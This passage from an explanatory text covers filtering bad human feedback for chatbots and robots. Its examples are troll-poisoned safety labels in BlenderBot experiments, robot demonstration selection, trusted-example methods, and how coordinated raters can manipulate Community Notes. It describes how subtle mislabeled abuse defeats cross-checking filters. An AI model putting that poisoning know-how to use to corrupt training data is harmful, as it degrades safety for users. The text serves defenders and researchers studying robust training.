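$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the cross-checking classifier assigns to the user's label, $\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. The filter removes messages with low scores. This method had 15% error against standard trolls. When all users were honest, it did not raise the error, while the other filters in the table raised it from 4% to 5% or 6% by removing good data.

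### Why the filters failed against subtle abuse

When trolls submitted only subtle abuse and marked it safe, every removal method did worse than no filter. Cross-checking can expose a false label only if the rest of the data supports the correct one. In this test all the subtle abuse came from the trolls, so none of it had a correct label. The cross-checking classifier learned from some trolls' messages that subtle abuse is safe, and then predicted "safe" for the other trolls' messages. The message filter caught only 12% of the bad messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were good.

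Some of those good messages were probably among the most useful for training the classifier. Suppose a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the collection they came from. The training set would contain about ten correctly labeled examples of abuse and 100 false ones. A classifier trained on these will sometimes predict "safe" for abuse that a helper labeled correctly, so the filter will remove it. Losing five of these ten examples does far more damage than losing five of the helpers' 90 safe messages.

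This explanation is incomplete. According to the study's detection figures, removing suspect users caught 63% of the bad messages and removed no good ones, yet it led to the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain this result.

Like the attackers in the ambulance example, these trolls concentrate their errors where honest users have given little or no evidence. A developer has to get somebody to label some subtle abuse correctly, because filtering the same data more strictly can't solve this problem.

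### BlenderBot 3 and its successor

Ju and colleagues also examined real messages that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Three paid workers judged each of 527 messages, and a majority rated 31% of them poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. About 13% of all the messages were rude or inappropriate. Scoring each message partly by the sender's other messages again identified poor ones more accurately than scoring each message on its own.

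In a larger sample, Xu and colleagues found that 34% of people's messages were bad, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. But people who behaved badly still gave useful feedback. When users flagged a reply as off topic, paid judges rated it good 39% of the time in ordinary conversations and 36% of the time in hostile ones, so the flags were about equally reliable in both. A developer who threw out all feedback from rude users would lose a lot of usable data. Thumbs-up ratings, however, were less reliable in hostile conversations.

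To build the successor, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict whether paid judges would call a reply good. They compared several sources of training data:

| Training data | Agreement with paid judges |
|---|---|
| About 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users | 80.7% |
| The same ratings, without users who often disagreed with a cross-checking model | 82.0% |
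| About 23,000 verdicts from paid judges | 88.8% |
| Paid verdicts and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

Using paid judges helped much more than filtering the users. The comparison somewhat favors the paid judges, because the test also measured agreement with paid judges.

The researchers then used the reward model to label the chatbot's past replies, and trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. They first tried this on a version with three billion weights. Training it to copy users' messages lowered the share of its replies that the reward model labeled good from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training it on the labeled replies instead raised the share to 90.4%.

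For the full-size model, Xu and colleagues also discarded well-rated replies from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, paid judges approved 94.4% of the model's replies, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In public use, the share of replies with a thumbs-up rose from 2.1% to 3.5%, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. These are good results for learning from users in general, but they don't show how much the user filter contributed, because the researchers did not train a full-size model without it.

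A chatbot can benefit from practicing replies to a troll's messages, even when it shouldn't imitate them. Xu and colleagues found conversations where the chatbot had replied unsafely, and trained the small version of the chatbot to change the subject in those conversations but not in safe ones. In the most hostile test conversations, this raised the share of safe replies from about 60% to more than 99%.

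### Choosing robot demonstrations

A demonstration has no separate label to check, so Tesla relies on graders who judge video clips. Robotics researchers have tried to measure something more direct, which is how much a demonstration helps the robot succeed. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate this influence without retraining the robot for each demonstration:

1. Train the robot on all the demonstrations.
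2. Let it attempt the task, and record each success as +1 and each failure as −1.
3. For each demonstration, estimate how much it raised the probability of the actions the robot took in each attempt.
4. Combine these estimates into a score, remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain.

The third step compares two sets of changes to the network's weights, the changes that training on the demonstration would cause and the changes that would make the robot's actions more likely. The more similar they are, the more the demonstration encouraged those actions. With $m$ attempts, the score of demonstration $d$ is

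$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j\, I(d,j)$$

where $R_j$ is the result of attempt $j$ and $I(d,j)$ is the estimated influence of the demonstration on the actions in it. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a low score.

Whether a smaller, better dataset improved results depended on the task. In a simulated task called Transport, which requires two robot arms, fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations gave better results than a standard model achieved with all of them. For lifting an object, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. But in a third task, removing almost any demonstration, including those that people had rated as low quality, made the robot perform worse.

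High-quality demonstrations can also teach the wrong strategy. Agia and colleagues trained a robot to put a recycling bin in its place. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then redistributed the weight in the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The robot trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. Two filters based on quality measures rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as worse, and robots trained on their selections kept sliding. Selecting demonstrations by their estimated effect on success raised the success rate to at least 84%. But this method used failed attempts with the altered bin, so the developer already had to know about the situation where the robot would fail.

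In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) scored demonstrations by how much they helped a network predict the actions in ten successful examples. From 100 real attempts to grasp a banana, 40 of which had failed, they kept 60. A robot trained on these succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival filter. The number they kept matched the number of successful attempts, which a developer may not know. Much smaller selections did worse because they covered fewer situations. Selecting individual moments instead of whole demonstrations had a similar problem, because it repeatedly chose the grasp and left out the approach to the object.

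Simpler filters can work too. *Learning from the Best* (2026) selected 50 of the 300 demonstrations by how smooth the movement was, and raised success on Transport by 16%.

An alternative is to keep the bad demonstrations and label them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tested this on laundry folding. The researchers ranked demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained robots on the top 30%, 50%, 80% or 100%. Without labels, adding worse demonstrations could make the robot worse. With labels for each demonstration's speed, quality and mistakes, the robot kept improving as the researchers added data. At test time, they asked for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The labels let the network learn from a clumsy attempt without treating it as the way to do the job.

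Labels do not always give an advantage. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared removing, weighting and labeling on 5,000 human demonstrations with three robot models. Labeling whole demonstrations by one measure of progress raised average success for all three models, but by only 0.6, 3.8 and 2.1 percentage points. For one model, removing poor demonstrations worked better than labeling them in every matched comparison. In repeats of the main comparison with different random starting points, labeling beat plain copying in six of nine runs.

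Yan and colleagues also warn that measures of progress can score preparation and recovery from mistakes too low. A filter based on such a measure could remove the recoveries that a robot learning by imitation most needs in its training data. Labeling keeps those recoveries in the data, so it is a reasonable first choice when a developer has enough data of mixed quality and doubts the quality measure.

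### What a small trusted set can do

Cross-checking and majority votes fail when most of the data are bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows how a learner can still use the good data if it has a few verified examples.

Suppose 10% of the ratings are honest and the rest come from nine groups of equal size, each pushing a different answer. Nothing in the ratings shows which tenth is honest, but a learner can narrow the possibilities to about ten answers, one of which is close to correct. This works because bad data either resemble the honest data too closely to move the answer far or differ enough to form separate clusters.

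The developer then uses verified examples to choose from the list. If each example rules out half the remaining answers, four are enough for a list of ten, and ten for a list of 1,000. In general, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The answers themselves come from the large untrusted dataset, so the developer needs verified examples only to choose between them.

The guarantee is loose when honest data are rare. If the honest data have spread σ and make up a share α of the total, the error in estimating their average can be roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about three times the spread when α is 10%. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list of candidate estimates can make the error as small as desired when the honest data follow a bell curve. The number of trusted examples this requires doesn't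 depend on how many features each example has, whereas averaging trusted examples alone would require more of them as the number of features grows. But the computation grows extremely fast as the target error shrinks, so the method is far from practical.

Both proofs assume that honest data has a regular shape, which real ratings may not have. The trusted examples must also cover the disputed cases. A set with no subtle abuse, for example, would not help against the trolls who defeated Meta's filters.

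Known answers can also help judge people. Ju and colleagues slipped one conversation with a known answer into each paid worker's assignment and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Even a few known answers can reveal a mistake that most raters share, which the Dawid–Skene method can't do.

### Community Notes: agreement between opponents

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, users write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

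Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the main formula. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term μ is the general average, and $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates notes. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually turns out to be political. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support that viewpoint can't explain. The system finds all these numbers by fitting past ratings, with a penalty that keeps them small. For the note to appear, $i_n$ must normally exceed 0.40.

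Suppose one camp is at −1 on the scale and the other is at +1, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. The first note gets 90 "helpful" ratings from one camp and 10 "not helpful" ratings from the other. If we ignore the penalty, the formula fits these ratings with $i_n = 0.3$, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. A second note is rated "helpful" by 70% of each camp, which gives it an $i_n$ of 0.5, so it appears.

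This makes simple vote-stuffing by one camp much less effective, but it also leaves most notes unpublished. In X's data up to January 2025, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

Coordinated users can still fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, found in simulations that a small group could push a minority of low-scoring notes over the threshold. They studied the main formula without X's other safeguards, so the full system is harder to manipulate. X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from users. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note doesn't appear. Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so if X asks 1% of users, they need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample.

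Opponents can also suppress good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the published algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings, including some from users who deliberately rated helpful notes down. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted. It also cites evidence that real contributors disproportionately rate notes they disagree with, so some of this pressure may exist without coordination.

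The main Community Notes formula also gives careful and careless raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) adds an estimate of each rater's quality. On heavily viewed notes, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy, and it resisted simulated attacks better.

Agreement between opponents doesn't prove a note is true, though. A note can pass by repeating a myth that both camps believe, and a correct note will stay hidden if one camp refuses to accept it.

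### Limits on influence, delays and release tests

A developer can limit the damage from bad teachers without identifying them, by capping how much each person contributes. If 1,000 honest users each submit five ratings and one attacker submits 5,000, the attacker supplies half the data. A cap of ten ratings per person reduces the attacker's share to 0.2% and still counts every honest rating. But an attacker with 500 accounts can again supply half the data, so a cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain. X, for example, requires a verified phone number from people who rate Community Notes.

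Caps can also reduce the influence of experts. In the earlier example, ten pharmacists outweighed 90 mistaken people by writing 20 statements each. With a cap of five per person, the pharmacists would contribute only 50 statements, and the mistaken ones would outnumber them. X uses a milder check. It recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if the score drops too far.

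Waiting before training gives a developer more evidence about each person. Suppose 2% of users are trolls, and a cross-checking model disagrees with 60% of a troll's labels and 20% of an honest user's. If the disagreements are independent, the evidence builds up like this:

| Disagreements | Probability that the user is a troll |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 label | 6% |
| 6 of 10 labels | 48% |
| 12 of 20 labels | 98% |

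Xu and colleagues used a fixed set of data from a period of more than three months, which let them judge users by their whole record. Community Notes delays notes that have just reached the "helpful" threshold so that more people can rate them. Neither case includes a comparison with immediate training, so the evidence for delay is indirect. Delay also makes the data older, which is a drawback for a product like Cursor that retrains every few hours. An attacker can also behave well until the developer trusts the account.

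Testing the finished model protects against bad data that the filters missed. The developer compares it with the previous version on examples whose answers did not come from the same users, and keeps the old version if the new one is worse. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that users' approval can't replace such tests.

An overall score is not enough to evaluate a model, because it can rise while the model becomes less safe with hostile users. When Xu and colleagues trained the small BlenderBot on replies that the reward model rated highly, its overall score rose by seven points, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64% to 60%.

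Rare faults are also easy to miss. Xu and colleagues' final comparison used 213 conversations. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in 1,000, a test of that size has an 81% chance of missing it. Testers can improve their chances by trying situations that are likely to cause trouble, such as the recycling bin with the altered weight, but they have to think of those situations first.

### The cost of removing honest users

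An accurate detector can still remove mostly honest people. Suppose 2% of a service's 100,000 users are trolls, and its detector catches 90% of the trolls but wrongly flags 5% of the honest users. It would flag 1,800 trolls and 4,900 honest users.

| | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Honest users | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |

Of the 6,700 people removed, 73% were honest. If half the users were trolls, as in SafetyMix, the same detector would remove 45,000 trolls and 2,500 honest users. A test with many trolls can therefore make a filter look much more precise than it would be on an ordinary product.

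The filter may still be worthwhile. It cuts the share of trolls from 2% to 0.2%, and losing a random 5% of honest users would hardly affect what the model learns. But detectors don't make their mistakes at random. Suppose 3% of honest users write in a particular dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of them. If it also flags about 4% of the other honest users, the total wrongly flagged is still 4,900. But the dialect's share of the honest data drops from 3% to 1.9%, and the next model learns the dialect less well.

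Cross-checking could easily mistake honest users for trolls. For example, a word may be an insult in most conversations but friendly among speakers of one dialect. A classifier trained mainly on other people's messages predicts "unsafe", while the dialect's speakers correctly mark the word safe. They disagree with the classifier repeatedly, just as a troll would. Judging people by their whole record makes the problem worse, because it treats a consistent difference as strong evidence of bad faith.

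People with minority views face the same risk. If most raters see nothing wrong with jokes about a small religious group, members of that group who mark the jokes as offensive can look unreliable. SafetyMix can't measure this harm, because all its honest users give the same correct labels. The robot that kept sliding the bin is a closer parallel, because the quality filters undervalued a less common strategy that worked.

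Community Notes takes account of both sides of the main political divide, but its scale does not separately represent a minority whose concerns cut across that divide. Adding more dimensions might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system could then select for agreement between people who differ only in something irrelevant, such as their taste in humor.

A developer can reduce these losses by giving suspect users less weight instead of removing them, or by labeling their data as the robotics researchers did. Reading what the filter removes also helps. In the example above, a random sample of 200 flagged users would include about 146 honest ones. If many of those honest users share a dialect or a point of view, the developer can add correctly labeled messages from that group to the detector's training data and check whether it still flags the group as often.
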